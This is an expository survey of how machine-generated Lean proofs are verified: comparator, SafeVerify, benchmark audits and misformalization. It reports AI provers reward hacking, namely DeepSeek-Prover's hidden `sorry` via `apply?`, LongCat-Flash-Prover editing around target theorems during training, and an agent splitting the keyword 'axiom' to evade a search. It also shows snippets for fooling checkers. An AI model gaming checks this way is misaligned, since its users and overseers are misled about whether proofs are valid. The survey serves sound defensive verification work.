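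Hard problems make this worse because valid proofs are rare. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 at a problem is a valid proof and one in 1,000 passes by exploiting a loophole. About ten out of eleven accepted attempts are then invalid, so training on them mostly teaches the model to use the loophole.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested the effect of training a four-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers. The task also had an exact checker, which scored every attempt. In every replication, training on one weakened checker gave a lower true score than training on the exact one. Training on a second weakened checker lowered the true score even more.

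The best-documented case in Lean involves the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and a tactic called `apply?`, which searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. The tactic also fills the goal with a hidden `sorry`, which Lean normally warns the user about. In versions before 4.20, an error elsewhere in the proof could suppress the warning.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce one of the model's answers, to a problem from the 2005 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The task is to prove that if any two rows of an n × n grid of 1s and −1s are orthogonal, then a block of 1s with a rows and b columns must satisfy ab ≤ n. The model's proof converted ab and n into another kind of number and back, which triggered the error. It then used `apply?` for the step ab ≤ n, the very statement it was supposed to prove. In Lean 4.9, the theorem never reached the kernel, but Lean reported no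 errors.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how often this happened. They ran the model on 659 Putnam problems in Lean 4.15 and requested an axiom report for every proof that compiled. The model either made independent attempts or used a tree search guided partly by which attempts compiled.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Still solved after the axiom check |
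|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent solutions depended on `sorryAx`, although all of them had passed a search for the word "sorry". Both methods produced more invalid solutions with the larger number of attempts. Vamshi and Yang don't claim that tree search caused the difference between the methods.

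The same audit found no such proofs from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. DeepSeek's model produced none on two sets of physics problems, perhaps because it had too little knowledge of the relevant Lean code to set up the trick.

A benchmark can rule out both `sorryAx` and added axioms by limiting which axioms a proof may use. The instructions for *FormalQualBench*, a set of theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, tell users to check every proof with comparator and permit only the three standard axioms.

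A model can also learn to exploit a loophole during training. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the success rate of their 560-billion-parameter model rose sharply around the 80th training step. Their scoring program checked that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, and the model had learned several ways to exploit this.

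They wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole file, and resumed training from step 80 with this check as part of the score. They then compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| | Trained with the loophole | Trained with the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| File also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

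The first model solved almost everything by the original criteria, but more than 70% of those solutions contained some form of cheating. The second model appeared much weaker by those criteria but produced far more proofs that passed the stricter check. That check still rejected 203 of the second model's 702 apparent solutions.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for such faults before training starts, by automatically feeding the scoring program large numbers of unusual inputs. For Lean, a developer could start with known tricks: a hidden `sorry`, an added axiom, a theorem inserted without being checked, and a malformed stored file.

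## Comparing a submitted proof with a trusted statement

An untrusted Lean file contains its author's version of the theorem as well as the proof. If the kernel accepts the file, the proof matches that version, but that version may not be the theorem the user wanted. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
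```

The `instance` line makes + mean multiplication for natural numbers, so `foo` states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. The file builds without errors, passes replay and has a clean axiom report, but Lean still prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. The kernel checked a valid proof of a true statement, so this isn't a kernel bug.

Replay doesn't even check that the theorem is present. In the DeepSeek case, the theorem never reached the kernel, so replay would have had nothing to reject.

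Rute proposed an official tool that compares the submitted theorem with a statement that a trusted person has written separately. Later in 2025, Henrik Böving built one, called comparator, at the Lean FRO to support AIMO, a series of competitions in which AI systems solve mathematics problems.

### What comparator does

The user supplies a *challenge* file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party supplies a *solution* file, which repeats the theorem and proves it. A short settings file lists the theorems to check and the axioms that the solution may use. Böving explains in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) that the design treats the challenge as fully trusted and allows the solution to be "arbitrarily evil".

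According to its page on Reservoir, comparator then takes these steps:

1. It builds the challenge and exports it to text. The export contains the statement as the elaborator produced it, along with every definition that the statement depends on.
2. It builds the solution in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. Building the solution runs its metaprograms, and the sandbox stops them from altering the challenge file or comparator itself. They can still write to the project's build directory, but comparator has already exported the challenge by then.
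3. It exports the solution to text in a separate sandboxed process. Comparator never loads the solution's compiled file into its own memory, because that file could contain malformed objects. An attacker who took over the export process could only send comparator more text to check.
4. It compares the theorem in the two exports, which catches a solution that proves a different statement or redefines something in it.
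5. It looks for axioms that aren't on the permitted list. This catches `sorry`, added axioms and native evaluation.
6. It runs the exported solution through the kernel, which catches theorems that a metaprogram inserted without a check.

The comparison in step 4 starts with the theorem's type, which must be the same expression in both exports. Comparator then compares the definition of every name in that expression, then of every name in those definitions, and so on. The solution can add its own lemmas and definitions, as long as the statement doesn't use them.

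Comparator also compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially, even if the statement doesn't mention them. Otherwise a solution could exploit the kernel's arithmetic shortcuts by redefining addition. Böving acknowledged a gap of this kind when he described an early version in October 2025, but he thought it an unlikely route of attack.

The comparison is literal, so comparator treats two expressions as different even if they are definitionally equal. It can therefore reject an honest solution, for example if an extra import makes Lean choose a different but equivalent definition for a symbol. But literal comparison keeps the code simple. In the early version, everything from the axiom check onwards took 176 lines.

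### One challenge, three solutions

Suppose the challenge is that the order of addition doesn't matter, and the settings permit only the three standard axioms:

```
theorem target (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := sorry
```

An honest solution can cite the library's proof:

```
theorem target (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

In both exports, the + sign refers to `instAddNat`, Lean's standard definition of addition for natural numbers. The statements match, the proof uses no forbidden axiom and the kernel accepts it, so comparator accepts the solution.

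Another solution changes what + means:

```
local instance fake : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem target (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.mul_comm a b
```

The statement looks identical to the challenge, and the kernel would accept the proof. But in the export, + refers to `fake` instead of `instAddNat`, so comparator rejects the solution at step 4. Reusing the name `instAddNat` for the false definition wouldn't help, because comparator also compares what the names stand for.

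A third solution assumes the result:

```
axiom shortcut (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a
theorem target (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  shortcut a b
```

Here the statement does match, and the kernel would accept the proof because it takes axioms as given. Comparator rejects it at step 5 because the axiom `shortcut` isn't on the permitted list. Searching the source for the word "axiom" would be a poor substitute, because a submission can avoid containing the word. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's submission to FormalQualBench that assembled the keyword from "ax" and "iom" while the file was building.

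### What comparator takes for granted

The user has to trust the challenge, its build settings and everything it imports. If an imported library defines a concept wrongly, the challenge and the solution share the mistake and comparator finds no difference. Comparator also can't check whether the challenge states the theorem its author had in mind.

Comparator's result can be trusted only if the user has not already built the solution on the same machine outside a sandbox. Code run during such a build could have changed the challenge file, and comparator would then check the solution against the altered statement.

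In July 2026 comparator's sandbox used a Linux program called landrun, which had a known vulnerability. Comparator's instructions told users to start it with an extra restriction that blocked the attack, and said that Linux 7.1 would fix the problem. A user can avoid relying on landrun by building the solution elsewhere and giving comparator the compiled files.

The benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds a second layer of isolation. It consists of 68 conjectures from a collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI model works on each conjecture in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and has full control of the copy of Lean there. Only the Lean source of its solution leaves that container. Comparator runs in another container with a clean copy of Lean, and neither container has network access. A model would therefore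 gain nothing by altering its own copy of Mathlib. The user still has to trust comparator, its sandbox and the kernel.

Comparator now comes with Lean, and users run it with `lake comparator`. Lean's reference manual says to always add the `--paranoid` option for solutions that may be malicious. This option checks the proof with several independently written kernels instead of only the official one.

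The extra kernels help unless they all share a fault. According to the Lean Language Reference, the official kernel and nanoda shared a fault in field extraction. If comparator had used only those two kernels, it would have accepted a bogus proof that exploited that fault.

Comparator accepts a proof only if every kernel in the user's settings accepts it, so each additional kernel makes it more likely that comparator rejects a valid proof. Lean4Lean, for example, rejects some valid proofs. When the kernels disagree, someone needs to find out why before calling the proof invalid.

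### When the challenge leaves a definition open

Some challenges ask for an object or an answer as well as a proof. The author then puts `sorry` in place of a definition, which creates a *definition gap*. Comparator's page gives a simple case:

```
def large : Nat := sorry
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

A solver can define `large` as 38 and prove that 37 < 38. Comparator checks that the definition has the right name and type, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by the kernel. These checks are enough here because any number above 37 is a good answer.

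It isn't enough when the challenge asks whether a conjecture is true:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge :
  RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

The author wants the solver to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False`, but the solver can fill the gap with `RiemannHypothesis`. The solver then only has to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which takes one step. Comparator accepts this solution because the definition has the right type and the proof is valid. Its developers therefore say that a further judge, possibly a person, must always check how a solution fills a definition gap.

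A program could be that judge here, since it only has to check that the answer is the word `True` or `False`. Other questions are harder to judge. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, a solver could define the answer as "the smallest number with that property". The author probably wanted an explicit number or formula, but there is no agreed test for what counts as explicit. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, another checking tool, gives this as the reason the tool doesn't check the form of an answer.

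It is often easier to write a statement that leaves no answer for the solver to fill in. Adamczewski and Bloom do this by asking for a proof of either the conjecture or its negation. One of their problems concerns the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

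If an answer has one standard form, such as a numeral, a person can also check the proposed answer and write it into the challenge before running comparator.

### Faster checks and what they miss

Comparator is slow because it starts from scratch each time and re-checks the library results that a proof uses. Xin and colleagues compared it with SafeVerify and `verify_proof`, which is part of Axiom Math's online service AXLE. They ran all three tools on the same machine, using 1,000 requests that AXLE had received. They left out Lean4checker, the original replay tool, because it doesn't compare proofs with a trusted statement.

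| Tool | Compares with a trusted statement? | Re-checks the proof in a kernel? | Isolates hostile code during the build? | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean4checker | No | Yes | No | Not measured |
| `verify_proof` | Yes | No | Yes, on Axiom's servers | 0.97 s |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes, but not the imports | No | 10.1 s |
| comparator | Yes | Yes | Yes | 95.7 s |

Lean4checker suits a project whose authors are honest and want to catch faults in Lean's bookkeeping. It is now part of Lean as leanchecker.

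SafeVerify adds the comparison with a trusted file, but it failed to catch the malformed number because it reads compiled files directly. According to its documentation, users should build untrusted code in a sandbox of their own. SafeVerify can also be too strict. It rejected seven solutions that the other two tools accepted, because Lean had given their private helper definitions different internal names in the two files.

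`Verify_proof` checks the statement and the axioms, but doesn't check that every theorem in the environment went through the kernel. A metaprogram that inserts an unchecked proof of `False` can therefore make it accept an invalid proof. Axiom Math doesn't plan to change this and directs users with untrusted code to the stricter tools.

The comparator tool agreed with `verify_proof` on all 938 requests it finished within ten minutes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both tools rejected 880 of them, and only the 58 accepted solutions could have revealed an invalid proof that `verify_proof` missed. Finding none is compatible with up to about 5% of accepted solutions being invalid. The requests also came from ordinary users, not from people trying to deceive the service.

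Speed matters most in reinforcement learning, where a training step may produce thousands of proofs and expensive processors sit idle while they are checked. In the October 2025 discussion, Böving reported that comparator took 20 seconds to check one Erdős proof, and he agreed that this was too slow for training. Others asked for a fast mode that would accept Mathlib's theorems without re-checking their proofs. He refused because people would then have to ask which version of the check a proof had passed.

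Rute accepted that the official tool should be strict but argued that developers also need a fast one. Without it, they would train models against weak checks and might not notice if a model learned to turn off the kernel.

Developers could run comparator only on proofs that have passed a fast check. In Axiom's sample, about 6% of requests passed. If comparator took its median time of 96 seconds on each of those, it would add an average of between five and six seconds per request. That may still be too slow for every training step, but developers could check a random sample of the accepted proofs and look for exploits before the model has learned to rely on them.

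### Who uses comparator

Most of the people who answered Rute's December 2025 question, *Does anyone use Comparator?*, hadn't tried it. Boris Alexeev, who had been using AI on Erdős problems, checked proofs by hand or with a script that he called easily exploitable. A member of ByteDance's Seed-Prover team said the team had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. They looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and compared the final theorems with the original statements.

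Several benchmarks have since adopted comparator. The Lean FRO's leaderboard, *Lean Eval*, counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution, and always runs both the official kernel and nanoda. FrontierMath Erdős also requires comparator to accept a solution. It gives models up to 72 hours and $300 for each conjecture, so a check that takes a few minutes adds almost nothing to the time or expense. PutnamBench, a leaderboard for competition problems, has used SafeVerify for some submissions.

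Early complaints were mostly about setting comparator up. Landrun worked only on Linux, and users had to build comparator, the exporter and their own project with matching versions of Lean. James Hanson, who had found several ways to fool Lean's tools, spent most of a day in January 2026 trying to run a one-line example, and succeeded only after going back to an older version. In February, Axiom Math's documentation for its hosted copy of comparator listed only Lean 4.21.0 as supported, which was several versions behind.

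The Lean developers began publishing matching releases in January and later put all the parts into Lean itself. Lean Eval still needs Linux and uses a different sandbox program, bubblewrap.

Alexeev was also put off by the rule against building the solution first, since people build a proof many times while writing it. Rute answered that authors can build their work as often as they like if the challenge is stored somewhere safe and the final check runs on a fresh machine. He thought that even a check that broke the rule would be worth running, because the attack the rule guards against was probably beyond the AI systems of the time. That assumption dates from December 2025 and is less safe now that models find kernel bugs.

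Many proofs also have no challenge, because the author or model wrote the theorem and the proof together. Rute suggested having a program extract a short challenge from the finished project. Böving called this an easy trap, since the supposedly trusted statement would then come from the untrusted file. Rute also raised a safer option, in which someone writes the statement again without copying it from the solution, then uses the submitted theorem to prove the new version. If the submitted theorem is weaker or has a hidden change of notation, that proof should fail.

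## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* separates two questions a reader may have about a formal proof, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can check whether a file contains a proof, but no kernel can check whether the theorem is the intended one, because the intended claim exists only in prose or in someone's head. Comparator can't check this either, since it takes the trusted challenge as given.

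Pollack points out that the reader can skip the proof and only has to read the unproved assumptions, the formal statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. He thought this was no harder than understanding the statement of an ordinary theorem. That seems too optimistic, because people who read prose fill in what the author obviously meant, often without noticing, while Lean uses exactly what the author wrote. This difference can lead to a *misformalization*, a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author or reader thinks it means.

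### How statements go wrong

In 2023, Ericson (2023), in *Will FLT be formalized soon?*, suggested on Lean's chat server that mathematicians would immediately accept a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By this theorem, xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Other users replied with jokes, including a one-line "disproof" by Oliver Nash:

```
example : 12^3 - (10^3 + 9^3) = 0 := rfl
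```

Lean accepts this, although 12³ is 1,728 and 10³ + 9³ is 1,729. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so the library defines a default value where a mathematician would call the result undefined. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, and so does dividing by zero.

Truncated subtraction can reverse a claim. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from the benchmark FormalMath. The theorem is that the numbers of the form a² + 1 are a strict subset of those of the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. This is true because the second expression equals (b − 2)² + 1, so it gives 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while the first gives the same numbers except 1. In Lean's natural numbers, however, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so the second set contains neither 1 nor 2. It is then a strict subset of the first, and the formal theorem is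 false.

Division by zero often exposes a missing condition. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, consider an engineer who measures y = φθ and estimates the unknown θ as y/φ. In prose, dividing by φ already suggests that φ isn't zero. In Lean the estimate is 0/0 = 0 when φ is zero, whatever θ is, so the author has to state the condition. Inverses of matrices work the same way. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, report a statement like this one from an AI agent:

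```
theorem one_mem (G : Set (Matrix (Fin 2) (Fin 2) ℝ))
    (hne  : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G
```

One formal statement is meant to say that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis and doesn't contain the identity.

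Leaving out a condition can make a formal statement more general without making it false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a linear algebra exercise in the benchmark ProofNet for omitting the textbook's assumption that a space has finite dimension, which they call essential. But the theorem holds without that assumption given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes.

If the hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the theorem is *vacuous*. An early version of the benchmark CombiBench had a fault of this kind. In simplified form:

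```
theorem smallest_period (w : Nat → Nat) (N : Nat)
    (hN   : 0 < N)
    (hper : ∀ i, w (i + N) = w i)
    (hmin : ∀ M < N, ¬ ∀ i, w (i + M) = w i) :
    N = 1
```

N is meant to be the smallest period of the sequence w, so `hmin` is the hypothesis that no smaller M is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so no sequence satisfies all three hypotheses. Lean will therefore accept a proof of N = 1 or of any other conclusion.

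The order of quantifiers matters too:

```
∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, n < m    -- true
∃ m : Nat, ∀ n : Nat, n < m    -- false
```

The first line means that every number has a larger one, and the second means that one number is larger than all numbers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large public collection of open and solved problems in Lean, includes a less obvious case. Erdős problem 944 asks whether a certain graph exists on some set of vertices. In one Lean entry for it, the set of vertices was declared at the top of the file, so the formal statement required such a graph on every set.

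Someone who reads only the theorem can miss a mistake in a definition it uses. Under a definition in the same collection, a group has *polynomial growth* if, for some constants C and d, at most C·nᵈ elements lie within n steps of the identity for every n. At n = 0 there is one such element, the identity, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. The definition therefore excluded even the integers. The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote a condition that was supposed to require a function to turn every loop in a region into a loop that can be shrunk to a point. It required only that some shrinkable loop exist. Such a loop always exists, so the condition had no effect.

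Finally, the author can change what the notation means. Jireh Loreaux's reply to Ericson was a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on these lines:

```
@[default_instance 500000]
instance foo : Pow Nat Nat where
  pow _ _ := 1
```

An instance declared above the theorem makes every power equal to 1, so the theorem looks like the real one but states that 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Loreaux joked about hiding the instance somewhere in 500 files of code.

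A false statement wastes the time of whoever tries to prove it, but it can't lead to an accepted proof of a wrong claim unless someone announces its refutation as a discovery. Weak and vacuous statements are more dangerous because they have valid proofs.

### When the displayed text misleads

Pollack also noticed that a reader sees text while the proof checker works on a data structure. If the reader can't rely on the text to match the data structure, a correct kernel is of little use. Freek Wiedijk later named the problem after him. As Kubota explains on the Isabelle mailing list, a system is *Pollack-consistent* if it correctly parses the formulas it prints. A *Pollack-inconsistent* system can print a theorem as text that it would parse as a different theorem.

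Rute's theorem `1 + 0 = 0`, in which + means multiplication, shows how this can happen in Lean. The local instance that gives + this meaning has no effect in other files. If another file imports the theorem, Lean still prints it as `1 + 0 = 0`, but someone who types that text into that file gets a false statement about ordinary addition.

Printing a theorem's statement does expose some tricks. Kyle Miller answered Ericson with a macro that intercepts any theorem named `FLT` and replaces its statement with `True`. The source still shows Fermat's Last Theorem, and the axiom report lists no axioms, but Lean prints the type of `FLT` as `True` unless the file has also tampered with the printing command.

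*Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of Bailey's guide for kernel authors, treats this as an open issue. Developers could write protective software, but Lean's users depend heavily on custom notation, which makes that harder. Lean can also print a term in full, with every hidden instance named. That works for `1 + 0 = 0`, but the full form of a research-level statement is too long to read comfortably.

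### The audit of five benchmarks

Benchmarks show how common misformalizations are, because many people have used the same statements for years. In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of the benchmarks miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other groups had copied, translated and corrected several of these, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total, many of them duplicates.

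The checkers are metaprograms that look for risky patterns. When one finds x / y in a statement, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that y isn't zero, and reports the division only if it fails. Others look for particular numbers that disprove the theorem, or for a contradiction among the hypotheses. They produced 4,833 findings, of these main types:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
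| Division, remainder or inverse that may involve zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers that may stop at zero | 796 |
| Function such as a logarithm, possibly outside its usual domain | 540 |
| Whole-number division, which may round | 538 |
| Unproved axiom | 199 |
| Counterexample to the theorem | 79 |

Most findings are warnings about statements that may well be correct. For 398 findings, Lean certified a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. Half of these are the ProverBench axioms mentioned earlier.

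The certified faults are only a small part of the total, because a program that looks for patterns can't compare a formal statement with the problem it was meant to express. It can't detect, for instance, that a Lean version left out the part of a competition problem that asked when equality holds. *Ground False* describes a closer study of ProofNet that combined attempted proofs, an AI judge and human review. It found 104 of 367 statements false and another 100 unfaithful in other ways, 56% in all. The automatic checkers had certified five faults in the original ProofNet. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60%, so it depends heavily on how carefully a collection was made.

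Such errors can push scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the corrections; afterward, one solved three and the other solved two. But repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a total score can look reasonable even when it measures little.

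### How accurately models formalize

Models now write many formal statements in addition to proofs, but until recently they wrote these statements badly. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) had AI systems read competition problems in English, formalize them and prove the resulting statements. The best combination of systems succeeded on about 36% of the problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested formal statements without proofs, using 227 theorems from university textbooks. If Lean accepted the model's statement as well-formed, AI judges graded whether it matched the original theorem.

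| System | Accepted by Lean | Also judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search and feedback from Lean | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Feedback from Lean raised the share of GPT-5.2's statements that were well-formed by an average of 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were statements that the judges rejected. A model that revises until the error messages stop can end up with a different theorem from the one intended.

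The two newest models probably did better than the last column suggests. GPT-5.2 was the only judge of their statements, and a further AI review attributed only 4 of its 54 rejections to translation errors. In one case GPT-5.2 had scored two essentially identical statements 10 and 2 out of 10. But the AI review misses about one error in six, nobody examined the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that formalizing a textbook theorem is now close to routine. They don't show how well models handle research papers that need new definitions.

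As models improve, a fallible judge becomes less useful for finding their mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 statements are wrong and the other 990 are correct, and the judge misclassifies a tenth of each group. It flags 9 wrong statements and 99 correct ones, so a person has to check 108 statements to find the 9 wrong ones.

A formal statement can also be true without expressing the problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 statements that a system had formalized and proved to check answers to mathematics questions. About 74% were true and non-trivial, but only an estimated 43% were faithful to the problem. The 43% is a rough estimate based on one person's review of 45 examples. For one question with the answer 129, the system proved that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

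### Proving the wrong Erdős problem

Open problems make misformalizations more visible, because a prover will solve the easiest statements first. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal conjectures contain a mistake that makes them easy, and a model solves 40 of those along with 10 of the 950 correct ones. Four out of five of its solutions then concern the wrong problem. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when people inspect the proofs and disproofs that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof finds for statements in the collection, they mostly discover misformalizations.

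The wording of Erdős problem 728 was flawed before anyone formalized it in Lean. In outline, the problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must exceed a fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a multiple of log n. As posted, the problem has an easy solution in which a and b both equal n, because a!·b! and n!·(a + b − n)! are then the same number and the other conditions hold for large n. The intended question was about values of a + b that exceed n by only about log n, but the wording set no upper limit.

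*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a first AI proof settled one reading of the vague problem, though it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that one. Participants on the problem's forum then agreed on an interpretation. On 5 January 2026, a user named Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version. The next day Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, produced a formal proof of it. The write-up calls this the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

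Accounts of problem 124 disagree. Aristotle proved a version in late 2025, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the proof relied on a weaker formulation than Erdős intended, and that nobody had noticed the weakness until the trivial proof appeared. *Formal Conjectures* lists the problem as proved and mentions only that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof didn't use. Both could be right, because the prose statement may already have been too weak before it was translated into Lean.

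Counts of solved problems need the same caution. *Formal Conjectures* credits a later DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, with resolving nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom appear to be counting the same results, but they describe nine statements from seven problems and consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

AI proofs of flawed formal statements have also improved the original problem statements. The draft of Erdős problem 918 in Formal Conjectures, which concerns infinite graphs, included the condition that certain subgraphs need exactly ℵ₀ colours, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number. AlphaProof found a trivial solution, which helped reveal that Erdős had meant "at most ℵ₀". The maintainer of the Erdős problems website now regularly clarifies problems in response to such findings.

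### Ways to test a statement

The simplest precaution is to keep a statement short and build it from library definitions that many people have used. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* says that Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal version matches the claim. *FormalQualBench* makes this check manageable by giving each problem its own small file, with one theorem and the definitions it needs. Its instructions explain how to check a proof but don't identify who checked the statements. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a similar set of 200 problems, reports that experts and doctoral students wrote its statements, which then went through a second round of human review.

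An author can still choose the wrong library definition. This happened with Erdős problem 274, which is about splitting a group into non-overlapping pieces that cover it. The author used Mathlib's general notion of a partition, which for subgroups requires only that the pieces generate the whole group. Many research topics also have no library definitions yet. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, rated 207 recent papers and found that Mathlib already had everything needed to state the main theorem of only 40. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors using library definitions prevents.

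Browning and colleagues did measure how reliable expert reading is. Over ten months they formalized the main theorems of 50 of those papers by hand, and reviewed each formalization for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit every file, asking the models to examine all the definitions, test special cases and look for a quick proof or disproof. People checked whatever the models reported.

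In 11 of the 50 formalizations, the AI audits found mistakes that careful experts had missed. For another seven papers, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem, for example, gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the bound fails, so a literal translation would have been false, and the formal version needs to assume ℓ ≥ 2. By early October, people had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the corrected statements. Those 40 are therefore not false, but some may still be too weak.

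Another approach is to prove consequences that a definition ought to have. Trying to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have revealed the fault in that definition at once. Formal Conjectures has 2,144 such test statements, 98% of them with proofs. This looks like one of the best ways to check new definitions, though the project doesn't report how many errors the tests caught.

Trying to refute the statement has a better record. It produced the 79 counterexamples in the June audit, and AlphaProof's disproofs regularly lead to corrections. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses refutation to measure how often translations are unfaithful. It takes reasoning steps that are mostly valid, alters them so that most become invalid, and has a model formalize both the original and altered steps. If a prover disproves the formal version of a valid step, or proves the formal version of an invalid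 one, the translation was probably unfaithful. The resulting error count is a minimum, because the prover will miss some errors. Refutation also can't catch a statement that is true but too weak. Of the 204 unfaithful statements in ProofNet, 100 weren't false.

Another check is to translate the Lean back into prose and compare the result with the original. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) did this for 398 results in theoretical computer science. A model that wasn't given the original wrote the prose version, and two other models checked it for consistency and looked for trivial encodings. The process kept 221 statements. No human check shows how many of those are faithful or how many good ones it discarded, so the benefit is unmeasured. A model may also infer the meaning from a name like `smallest_period` and describe what the author intended rather than what the Lean says, so it makes sense to replace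 informative names before translating.

The most demanding test is to have two people or models formalize the theorem independently and then prove the two versions equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of statements that their AI judges had accepted. An expert had also approved one statement in each pair. An automatic search proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 whose code differed substantially. The other 70 remained undecided, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ. Equivalence proofs also exposed errors by the judge GPT-5.2, which had graded the two statements differently in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

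An equivalence proof can be trivial, however, because any two proved theorems imply each other. In this sense, Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Zhang and colleagues guarded against trivial proofs by checking that each proof used the statement it started from. Proving the two sets of definitions equivalent before anyone has proved the theorem avoids the problem more thoroughly.

Even a genuine equivalence between two formal statements shows only that the formalizers understood the theorem in the same way. Two people independently translating Erdős problem 728 from the website would probably have written equivalent statements, both without the upper limit.

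## Proofs about programs and the software that runs

A program's specification is a formal statement, so it can be wrong in all the ways that a formal theorem can. As with verified checkers, the program that the theorem describes also differs from the machine code that users run.

### A sorting function that returns an empty list

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a sorting function that meets this specification:

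```
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, Sorted (f l)
```

`Sorted` means that no number in the list is larger than the one after it. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so a function that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification. The kernel correctly accepts a proof that the function meets it.

Some obvious repairs also fail. If the output must have the same length as the input, the function can return a list of zeros. If the same numbers must appear in both, it can drop duplicates and turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The specification has to require that every number appears equally often in both lists:

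```
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ l, Sorted (f l) ∧ ∀ n, count n (f l) = count n l
```

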